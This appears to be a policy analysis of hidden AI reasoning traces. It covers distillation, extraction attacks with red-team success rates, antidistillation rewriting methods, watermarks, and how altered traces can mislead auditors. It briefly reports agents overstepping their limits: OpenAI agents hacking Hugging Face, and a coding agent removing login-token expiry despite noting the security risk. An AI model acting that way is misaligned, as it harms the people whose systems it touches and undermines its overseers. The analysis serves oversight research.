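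Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One person familiar with the talks said possible safeguards include barring evaluators from working at two labs at once and having staff watch them.

This worry seems manageable when traces go to auditors. An auditor investigating the login test needs one trace, far fewer than a rival would need to train a student model. A single trace containing hazardous detail could do harm, but security checks and a controlled environment are designed for such cases. The proposal to give businesses full traces is harder to defend. A large customer would receive them in bulk every day, and a distiller could pose as such a customer or buy access through one.

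In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of deeper access on three auditing tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model's internals it could see.

| Auditor's task | What the auditor examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger network |
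| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four language models | A first step into the internals, with little gain from going deeper |

These results suggest that a provider unwilling to grant deep access could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. This would not work if the auditor suspects the provider of substituting evidence, and a reasoning trace that the provider has decrypted raises the same suspicion. Goyal and colleagues did not test traces as a kind of access, so the value of a trace to an auditor remains unmeasured, but the same method could measure it.

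### Who chooses the auditors, and who is left out

Vetted access depends on who does the vetting, which at present is mostly the provider. A government could do it instead, but in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design its reviews of new models. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. She also pointed out that most researchers who can evaluate the leading models work for the labs that build them.

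Kalkar and colleagues would give the job to an oversight body separate from both company and auditor, which would have to recruit from the same small field. Evaluators and lab employees in that field often share friends, professional networks and views about which risks matter. The researchers warn of a "monoculture". They also have a stake in the outcome, since they belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation.

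Providers bear the loss if an auditor leaks, so they have a reasonable claim to some say. That justifies a security check on the people who see the traces, but not control over what those people conclude, which companies have also sought. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. The company lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text.

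In November, OpenAI announced four outside assessments and in many cases kept the right to approve each team member, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Auditors may also hold back when no contract requires it. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in had shaped their drafting and redactions.

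Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than either side, should decide what to leave out of the public version. The report would include the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. This would let a company protect dangerous details without also letting it hide embarrassing findings.

Vetted access gives ordinary users little, even when it is well run. The developer whose agent weakened the login system would still see an empty field, and auditors will never examine most incidents of that size. Defenders of vetted access can answer that people rely on many things they cannot inspect. Hall and colleagues observe that few people can judge the encryption behind an online payment, and that the public relies instead on certification, testing and professional standards.

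That answer works only if the public knows what the auditors check. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies outside the briefing would not know enough about the reviews to take part. If other AI companies cannot tell what a review involves, users have even less reason to feel reassured when a model passes one.

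### The disputed questions

The choice between hiding traces, publishing them and opening them to vetted parties depends on these questions of fact:

- How much more does a student model learn from full traces than from what customers already get? If the difference is small, hiding traces does little to prevent copying.
- Can filters separate hazardous traces from harmless ones well enough for a provider to publish the harmless ones?
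- Does antidistillation work on reasoning traces, and can people still rely on the result? Success here would remove much of the conflict between publication and protection against copying.
- How often do summaries misdescribe the reasoning, and how much does this cost the people who use them? The case for giving users the full text is weaker if a summary serves nearly as well.
- Would publishing traces lead companies to train them into something more presentable, and does hiding them keep them informative? OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy depends on both.
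- Would users notice and report misbehaviour that the provider's monitors miss? Pluralistic monitoring has little to offer if they would not.
- How many more problems does an auditor find with traces than with logs and additional queries? This determines how hard a regulator should press for them.
- Can an auditor confirm that a trace is complete and unaltered without relying on the provider's word? Vetted access is worth much less if the provider can choose or change the evidence.

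## Does hiding outputs prevent copying and misuse?

Hiding a reasoning trace hinders copying only if the text stays hidden and a student model learns noticeably less without it. Whether hiding it also reduces misuse depends on what people would have done with the better copy they could have trained with the trace. Providers and researchers have measured how often hidden text leaks and how much student models learn from it, but there is little evidence about harm.

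### Whether the text stays hidden

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the three providers then blocked the method. The researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text, but on 120 programming problems its length mostly matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. This suggests that little was missing but does not confirm the wording. The providers' fixes do not undo any copying that had already happened.

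OpenAI has since tested its newer defences with automated red-teaming, in which AI models act as attackers. Some attacks targeted the reasoning behind an earlier request, and others targeted the reasoning behind the current one. OpenAI reports that the average success rate for earlier requests was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For current requests, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to OKDiario. The table applies these rates to the 16,000 extraction requests in the campaign that OpenAI detected in July.

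| Reasoning sought | Model | Success rate | Successes in 16,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | 8,640 |
| From an earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 32 |
| From the current request | GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 3,664 |
| From the current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | 144 |

The last column does not estimate what happened in July, because OpenAI did not say which models those requests targeted.

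Even 144 traces would be a very small training set. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) used 10,000 examples for most of its experiments on small student models. An attacker would need about 1.1 million attempts to collect that many traces at the new rate for current requests, compared with about 44,000 at the old rate. Anthropic has attributed more traffic than that to each of four Chinese labs. Attackers could therefore make up for the lower rate by making more attempts, if OpenAI let them continue.

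Rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in practice. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI pooled the results of six attacking models, which adapted to the system's responses but could not see inside it. People may find weaknesses that these models did not try, including some in the software around OpenAI's model. Real attempts also depend on earlier ones. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker finds something that works about once in 500 attempts, and can then repeat it, perhaps thousands of times, until OpenAI notices.

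Real campaigns differ from the test in some ways that favour OpenAI. A real attacker has to keep opening accounts, and every week OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Its evidence comes from traffic on its own platform.

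Unlike OpenAI's figure, this one reflects real attackers, but it is harder to interpret because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The total also falls whether Anthropic's filters block distillers or the distillers move to another provider, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. No independent auditor has confirmed the result, and Anthropic admits it does not know how long the defences will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

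The safeguards also affect honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive, but it also falls on people whose requests the filters block by mistake. Anthropic says this happens to fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains, so obtaining far fewer should weaken the model. How much weaker it becomes depends on how many outputs the developer could obtain before. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If each had yielded a reasoning trace, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 1.5 million, more than the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3, a public collection for training reasoning models. Many of those exchanges probably yielded no trace,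 so the number left could be much smaller.

### Did hidden reasoning reach Kimi K3?

Panfilov and colleagues found similarities between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and American models on some of their 90 questions. This is the best public evidence that a rival's model has learned from hidden traces, which would mean that concealment had failed outside the laboratory.

One question was about photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. The researchers gave K3 the opening words of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, which restated the problem. Like Opus, K3 then recast the photons as particles called free fermions and noted a complication at the boundary of the ring. K3's visible answer also had the same first heading as Opus's, and the next two sentences were almost identical.

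The shared method is weak evidence of copying, because physicists commonly solve such problems this way and any well-trained model might do the same. The shared heading and wording are harder to explain as coincidence. The opening words alone did not cause the resemblance to Claude, since Inkling and a DeepSeek model showed nothing similar, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*.

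The resemblance could still have other explanations. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's visible answers, which would be distillation but would not require hidden text. Moonshot may also have trained it on reasoning that Anthropic showed openly, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Or K3's training data may have included text that other people generated with Claude and posted online.

Another possible explanation is that a developer can produce text that partly resembles a hidden trace without ever obtaining the trace. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed traces for DeepSeek's R1 from its visible outputs and compared them with the real traces, which DeepSeek publishes. On a scale from 0 to 100 for shared words and word fragments, the reconstructions scored 52.8, even though the model that wrote them had been trained on reasoning from a much weaker model. A model without this training scored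 35.4.

Training data, account records or server logs could distinguish between these histories. Moonshot and DeepSeek were later accused of training newer models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, but nobody has independently published such records for that allegation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

### Whether a student needs the hidden text

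In the experiment behind OpenAI's mixed results on exact traces, each training run started from the same pretrained student model and used a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that customers can already see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

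The student with exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a student to reproduce the examples. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice problems. This reversed the lead except at the largest computing budget tested, according to OKDiario.

Other accounts report this result differently. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets". This is compatible with OKDiario's account and suggests that the budget refers to the computing used when the student answers, not during its training. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that students with exact traces outperformed the others after both stages, but does not mention the budget, even though it determined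 which student won.

Reinforcement learning may shrink the advantage because the student discovers useful steps through its own practice. The budget could matter if training on long traces teaches the student to reason at length, which helps only when the budget is large enough for it to finish. OpenAI's comparison does not establish either explanation.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That conclusion is reasonable for attackers using a large budget, as someone looking for a valuable software flaw might well do. But the advantage reversed at lower budgets, and none of the three accounts gives the scores, so readers cannot tell how large either effect was. The comparison also measures only what reasoning traces add, and a student model trained without them can still learn from the visible outputs.

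Zhang and colleagues tested whether a copier could do without the real reasoning traces. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions and collected its answers and summaries. Another model then wrote a plausible reasoning trace for each answer, with help from either R1 or a much weaker open model. These traces did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning, as long as a student model could learn from them.

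The table gives the percentage scores of one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three tests. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Additional training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
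| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Reconstructed traces, with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| The weaker model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Reconstructed traces, with the weaker model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |

The gains look largest against the students trained on answers and summaries, which are a poor baseline because that training made them worse. The damage was clearest in programming, where scores fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues think this drop is partly due to a mismatch between the format of the training text and the format the programming test requires. They also suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for MATH500, so further training could do more harm.

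A fairer comparison is with R1's own traces, which anyone can use without using OpenAI's models. The student model trained on reconstructed traces scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on R1's traces, the same on JEEBench, and 4.3 points lower on LiveCodeBench. With a different student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1's traces worked better on both MATH500 and JEEBench. The modest benefit is unsurprising, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these tasks. On MATH500, R1 scores 91.6 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scores 91.4 percent.

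The results for the weaker model are closer to the situation of a lab that wants to copy a model better than any open one. In these results, training the student on reconstructed traces beat training it on the helper's own traces by 10.0 points on MATH500 and 11.9 on JEEBench. Compared with no extra training, however, the student gained only 2.0 and 3.3 points, and it got worse at programming.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1 as the target to find out how much real traces would have added. Traces reconstructed with the weaker helper brought Qwen to 71.8 percent on MATH500, and real traces brought it to 72.2 percent. On JEEBench, the score was 36.3 with reconstructed traces and 43.7 with real ones, compared with 21.6 for a student trained on answers alone. If DeepSeek had hidden R1's reasoning, a copier using this method would have lost almost nothing on MATH500, but about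 a third of the benefit of real traces on JEEBench.

Copying of this kind is also cheap and hard to spot. The 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, and they were ordinary questions, so a filter that looks for attempts to extract reasoning would have nothing to catch. With R1's help, 5,000 questions brought Qwen to 67.0 percent on MATH500, below its starting point, and 15,000 brought it to 80.8. (This comparison gives 77.6 percent for 10,000 questions, slightly higher than the 76.0 in the main results.)

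A provider could make reconstruction harder by withholding summaries too. Without them, Qwen's score fell from 76.0 to 71.8 percent on MATH500, barely above the untrained student's score, and from 43.7 to 41.6 percent on JEEBench. But customers would lose the only account of the reasoning they can read.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding reasoning makes models less transparent to users without preventing theft, but their results show only that small student models can learn mathematics and science from reconstructed traces, and that exact traces are sometimes unnecessary. The results show no comparable gain in programming, and the researchers did not test agents that work through long tasks with tools, where OpenAI's experiment showed some benefit from exact traces.

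Better reconstructions may narrow that difference. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a method for writing traces in the style of the student's model family. The traces are meant to be useful for training, not to reproduce what the teacher wrote. If methods like this become reliable for programming, hiding the original traces will provide less protection.

### Whether concealment reduces harm

Hiding outputs can make a copied model worse without preventing an attack. It prevents harm only if someone wants to misuse the copy, the hidden reasoning would have given the copy an ability that matters for that misuse, and the person has no equally useful alternative. The Frontier Model Forum says only that replicating a model without its safety measures "may lead to" the use of powerful AI without them.

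Anthropic's example closest to actual harm is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The assessment supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but it does not identify a victim or establish how much of the model's skill came from American reasoning traces.

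Anthropic also says that Moonshot's Kimi service forwarded Claude a request, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. This request went to the original model rather than a copy, so hiding Claude's reasoning would have made little difference to someone who wanted its answer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a student model can learn a teacher's skills without its restrictions. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash's outputs to improve the financial reasoning of students based on an American model. DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects. The students improved at finance, but their censorship stayed at the level of the original American model.

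This fits the providers' claim that skills can transfer without safeguards. Political censorship differs from refusing to help build a weapon, though. The students also kept the American model's existing behaviour on the subject, so a student that begins with safeguards might keep them when trained on harmless material. Yu and colleagues, who work for the AI company CTGT, also found that a student trained on its own outputs scored as well as the one taught by DeepSeek. For a narrow skill like this one, a developer may gain nothing from copying a stronger model.

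A distiller who cannot get traces from one provider may try another. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The claim is unverified. If it is true, the restrictions protected Anthropic's investment but protected the public less than the fall in extracted tokens suggests.

A small number of confirmed attacks would not prove that copied models are safe, because people can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider sees what they ask, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Even imperfect hiding could help by delaying a capable copy while software companies fix flaws. Neither OpenAI's success rates nor Anthropic's token counts measure that delay.

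Research on adversarial examples, another kind of attack, gives secrecy some support. These are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a malicious file changed so that a security filter accepts it. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can develop the altered input on a substitute and hope that it also fools the target. Researchers tested nine such attacks across 181 models, some with defences against altered inputs and some without. The attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended.

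The researchers then analysed the contest as a game. As an invented example, suppose an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time when the attacker's substitute model matches the target and 30 percent when it does not. An attacker who knows whether the target has defences can choose a matching substitute and succeed 60 percent of the time. If the defender decides at random, with equal odds, whether to use defences and keeps the choice secret, the attacker's average success falls to 45 percent. The researchers found that revealing whether the target has defences can sometimes be enough to damage security.

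That is a reason for a provider to keep some details of its defences secret. It has little bearing on hiding reasoning traces from distillers, who want the text itself and don't need to guess how the provider defends its model. A game with only an attacker and a defender also leaves out outside researchers who might find and report flaws.

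## Can reasoning be rewritten so that people can read it but other models learn less from it?

Since 2025, researchers have proposed at least six antidistillation methods, which alter a reasoning trace so that it still explains the answer but makes poor training material for other models. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on mathematics problems, with student models much smaller than those a rival lab would train.

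### Two requirements in conflict

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, write the provider's task as a constrained problem. Let rᵢ be the model's trace for question i, and let T be a procedure that turns it into an altered trace T(rᵢ). The final answer stays as it was. The provider looks for the T that solves:

minimise Perf(student trained on the altered traces), subject to Sim(rᵢ, T(rᵢ)) > τ for every i

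Perf is the student's test score, Sim measures how similar the altered trace is to the original, and τ is the lowest similarity the provider will accept. Without the constraint, the provider could keep a student from learning anything by sending gibberish, which would also be useless to a reader.

Much depends on how the provider measures similarity. If it counts shared words, a long trace scores almost perfectly even after someone deletes the only sentence expressing doubt.

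### Removing self-talk and moving conclusions

Ding and colleagues argue that people and student models rely on different features of a reasoning trace. Their method, PART, turns self-talk, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's", into plain statements and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. In one example, the original trace opens with "Okay, let's see" before getting to a programming puzzle about three restaurant workers with radios. The rewritten trace starts with the goal of the puzzle and then describes the workers in the third person.

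People can follow an argument whether the conclusion comes before or after the steps. A language model usually has to write out the steps before it can state the conclusion, so a student model that learns to put the conclusion first loses much of the benefit of reasoning.

The case for removing self-talk comes from the mathematics of training. At each position the student gives every token i a score zᵢ, which it converts into a probability pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ. If the teacher's trace has token y at that position, the training loss is −log p_y. The derivative of this loss with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ for every token except y, and p_y − 1 for y itself. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient:

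Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

This sum measures how strongly one token pushes the student to change its scores. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. If the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. If the student gives it 0.1, the sum is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.62, which is 81 times as large, so unlikely tokens dominate training.

Ding and colleagues found that students kept assigning low probabilities to words like "Hmm" and "Wait" as training went on. They conclude that removing these words takes almost nothing away from a reader but removes much of the student's training signal. The derivation supports only part of this. A large gradient means that a token changes the student a lot, but the change may not improve its reasoning. If "Wait" does help, it may do so by teaching the student to stop and check its work, in which case the word is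 also informative to a human reader. The published scores are for both edits together, so we can't tell from them which one matters more.

The table gives average scores on four tests, two in mathematics, one in programming and one in science. The first five students learned from about 17,000 traces, and the last from about 114,000.

| Student model | Trained on original traces | Trained on PART traces | Share of score kept |
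|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.40 | 25.89 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.93 | 42.26 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.01 | 35.83 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.80 | 49.76 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.76 | 63.65 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, larger collection | 56.06 | 43.60 | 78% |

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 54.17 to 46.88 percent, or by about two problems. The relative drop was 13.5 percent.

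Average scores for students trained on PART traces were 78 to 91 percent of those for students trained on the original traces. The share of the improvement from training that they kept may have been much smaller, but Ding and colleagues do not report the students' scores before training. A distiller could also compensate by using a larger student, since the 14B model trained on PART traces scored about as well as the 7B mathematics model trained on the originals.

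Collecting more traces seems to help less when they have been rewritten. With the larger collection, the 7B mathematics model gained 6.1 points from original traces but only 1.3 from rewritten ones, although the two collections also differ in content.

The evidence that PART preserves information is weaker than it looks. Ding and colleagues used each original trace as a search query, with the PART version and a summary among the candidates. The search matched 90.1 percent of queries to the PART version and 7.3 percent to the summary. This test shows which version was closer to the original, but not how much information either kept. On the underlying similarity scale, where identical texts score 1, PART versions averaged 0.950 and summaries 0.889, so a text can lose a lot of detail and still score high.

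The researchers also collected 31 questionnaires, which gave 124 comparisons. Half compared PART with the original, and most participants judged the two about equally informative. They rated how informative a trace seemed, which is easier than using it to find a mistake.

### Changing the words as the model writes them

PART edits a trace after the model has finished it. Other methods alter the trace as the model writes it. The best known, proposed in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changes how the service picks each token. In its simplest form, the service multiplies the probability of token v by e^(λΔ(v)), where Δ(v) estimates how much learning that token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength. The provider does not know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates Δ(v) with a small stand-in model that runs alongside the teacher.

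This often damages the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 2,470 mathematics problems at a fairly high strength. Repetition made up 41 percent of the tokens, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 56.0 to 36.3 percent. One of the paper's altered traces contains the phrase "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber".

Estimates of how much accuracy the teacher loses vary widely. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at strengths up to 0.107. In Hartman and colleagues' test, the teacher's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 38.6 percent at a strength of only 0.08. The two teams may have configured the method differently in other respects.

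DOGe (defensive output generation) retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher still performs well but students trained on its text do not. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that the provider must retrain to adjust the strength of this defence. They also found that DOGe's traces often repeated the same phrases.

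In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on, CALA, that adjusts the teacher's token scores. The stand-in student is needed only to train the add-on, so serving customers takes less computation than with antidistillation sampling. The provider can change the add-on's strength at any time.

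CALA limits the student model's learning somewhat better than antidistillation sampling does, but strengthening it also makes the teacher much less accurate. On GSM8K, with the teacher at about 79 percent accuracy, the student scored 47.3 percent under CALA and 50.4 percent under antidistillation sampling. Going from CALA's weakest tested setting to its strongest cut the student's score by 21 points and the teacher's by 25.

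Dao and colleagues also describe traces that end in the right answer after incoherent reasoning, a problem that accuracy alone would not reveal. In a blinded check of 50 traces from each method, 36 from CALA and 31 from antidistillation sampling contained strictly valid reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Editing a finished trace

Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace, and they used an automated search to find the instruction that most harmed stand-in student models. The instruction it found asked for formal, highly technical vocabulary, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience". These rewrites harmed students far more than PART did. A small Llama model scored 57.7 percent on GSM8K after training on ordinary traces, 8.6 percent after training on rewritten ones, and 5.2 percent after training on the answers alone, so the rewritten reasoning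 helped it very little.

When the researchers asked the teacher itself to reason in the same style, students learned nearly as much as from ordinary traces, so difficult vocabulary does not explain the effect. The rewriting model may have dropped or compressed steps that the students needed. A language model rated the rewritten traces almost as highly as the originals for coherence, naturalness and readability, but those ratings do not measure whether the two versions contain the same reasoning.

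The rewriting also made the teacher's answers more accurate, by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on a harder mathematics test, because the rewriting model corrected mistakes. When the rewriter was the same size as the teacher, this gain disappeared and the small Llama student still scored 30.2 percent.

Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes whole sentences from a model's reasoning. A language model refers back to earlier text through components called attention heads, and some heads concentrate on a few sentences that strongly influence what follows. TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from these heads. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks, and leaves the final answer unchanged.

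Student models generally did worse on mathematics after training on these shortened traces, while deleting random sentences instead had much less effect. TARS did not reduce student accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | What it changes | Cost to the provider | Quality for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART | Self-talk and the position of conclusions | About 4% more computing; same answers | As informative as the original, according to most survey participants |
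| Antidistillation sampling | Every choice of token | 89.2 seconds per batch instead of 25.8; less accurate answers | 2.71 out of 5, against 4.01 for originals |
| DOGe | The teacher's last layer | Retraining to change the strength; some loss of accuracy | 2.40, against 4.01 |
| CALA | Token scores, through an add-on | 31.5 seconds per batch instead of 25.8; less accurate answers when strong | More fluent than antidistillation sampling on two tests |
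| Ma and colleagues' rewriting | The wording of a finished trace | A second model for every trace; similar or better answers | 3.83, against 4.01 |
| TARS, ten sentences deleted | Doubts, plans and self-checks | One extra pass through the teacher; same answers | 4.05, against 4.62, on harder mathematics; 3.12, against 4.89, on GSM8K |

Language models gave all the ratings in the last column except PART's. The TARS ratings come from a different judge than the others, so the ratings are mainly useful for comparison with the originals in the same test.

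### Marks that reveal later copying

Rewriting can also help a provider prove that someone copied its model. Ma and colleagues had the rewriting model hide a meaningless equation, x137 = 666, in 10 percent of traces. A student trained on the marked traces tends to learn the equation. The provider can then give a suspected copy the first half and see whether it supplies the second.

With five such queries, the test identified one student in every trial and another in 98 percent of trials. It identified a third student in 55 percent of trials, and in 99 percent with 20 queries. It almost never flagged models that had not learned from the teacher. The researchers also tried to remove the mark by filtering the traces, paraphrasing them or using a specialised training method. The mark remained detectable each time, and the student became less accurate.

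A mark like this could help settle disputes like the one over Kimi K3, where the public evidence is a resemblance between texts. It does not prevent copying, and it serves a different purpose from the labels that some laws require on AI-generated content. Even a positive result would show only that marked text had entered the training data, perhaps from outputs that customers had posted online. A provider's claim would be more convincing if it had deposited the secret phrase with an independent party beforehand, since otherwise it could be accused of choosing the phrase after examining the suspected copy.

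### Whether a distiller can undo the changes

Most of these experiments stop once the student has learned to imitate the traces, but a serious competitor would probably continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added this stage to a test of antidistillation sampling. When the defense was applied at low and mild strengths, the student trained on altered traces ended up almost level with one trained on clean traces. Both did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

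Even those two strengths cut the teacher's performance by 10 and 30 percent, which the researchers consider too much for a commercial product. The damage to the student lasted only at the highest strength, which cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent, so the student was learning from a very bad teacher. The experiment used one very small student, with half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for every model or defence.

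Libon and colleagues found that conclusions about the same defence can change with the resources the distiller is assumed to have, such as the number of queries and how much the interface lets it control the response. Simple cleaning of the collected text made students noticeably better. Hartman and colleagues found that choosing among several responses let a distiller recover some of the loss under antidistillation sampling, but hardly any under TARS. Dao and colleagues let a distiller discard the most unusual fifth of CALA's traces, which raised the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6 percent at the strongest setting.

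Ma and colleagues' rewriting held up better, since paraphrasing the traces before training made the students even worse. They did not test reinforcement learning.

PART may be easier to reverse because it keeps so much of the original reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had already built useful mathematics traces from only answers and summaries, and a PART trace gives a distiller much more information. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. If they are right, the similarity constraint is a weakness, because the information that makes an altered trace useful to readers also helps a distiller recover the original.

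A defence can still be worthwhile if undoing it takes the distiller time and money. But Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against unsophisticated distillers may falsely reassure auditors and policymakers. An auditor asked to accept altered traces for the sake of security should therefore ask which distillers the provider tested them against.

### What a reader of an altered trace learns

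A rewritten trace can be fluent, informative and correct but still differ from what the model wrote, which matters more to an auditor than the trace's style. The coding agent in the login example, for instance, might have written "Wait, the expiry may be there for security" in its original trace and then removed the expiry of login tokens anyway.

An auditor who knew about the edits could accept a version that dropped "Wait" and kept the doubt as a plain statement. Moving the conclusion to the front is more of a problem because the auditor could no longer tell whether the model considered security before deciding or justified the decision afterwards, though they could still judge whether the argument was sound. Telling the auditor about the reordering would keep them from being misled, but it would not restore the evidence of the original order.

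TARS would mislead the auditor more seriously, because it deletes expressions of uncertainty first. The remaining trace could make the agent look careless when it had noticed the danger and gone ahead anyway. A general notice that some sentences are missing would not help much. The provider could mark each gap, but that would defeat the aim of making the deletions hard to detect.

Ma and colleagues' rewriting has the opposite fault, because if the rewriting model corrects an error, the trace shows sound reasoning that the original model never did. Even an auditor who was warned about the rewriting could not use the trace to judge the original model without knowing which steps had changed. Non-specialists would also struggle to follow a text written to be obscure to them. A hidden equation is easier to accept, provided the auditor knows about the practice and can get the phrase in confidence.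 Otherwise, the auditor might mistake the phrase for a sign of malfunction.

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and CALA raise a different problem because the defence influences the reasoning as the system writes it. The reader sees the text that the system generated on the way to its answer, so the record is authentic in a narrow sense, but an odd step might come from the defence and not from the underlying model. Safety tests run with the defence switched off would not describe the system that customers use.

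A provider may lose little by disclosing that it rewrites traces. A simple count of self-talk words can identify 88 percent of PART traces while wrongly flagging 1 percent of originals, so a distiller would probably notice the rewriting without being told. Providers may still prefer secrecy. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, revealed a defence that silently adds made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions. This defence changes the model's input rather than its trace, but the customer is equally unaware of it.

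If a provider edits finished traces, it can keep the originals and give an auditor both versions. Methods that alter the trace while the model is writing it leave no original to keep. The auditor would have to ask for a new run with the defence switched off, and the model might reason differently the second time.

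## What users and application developers lose when reasoning is withheld

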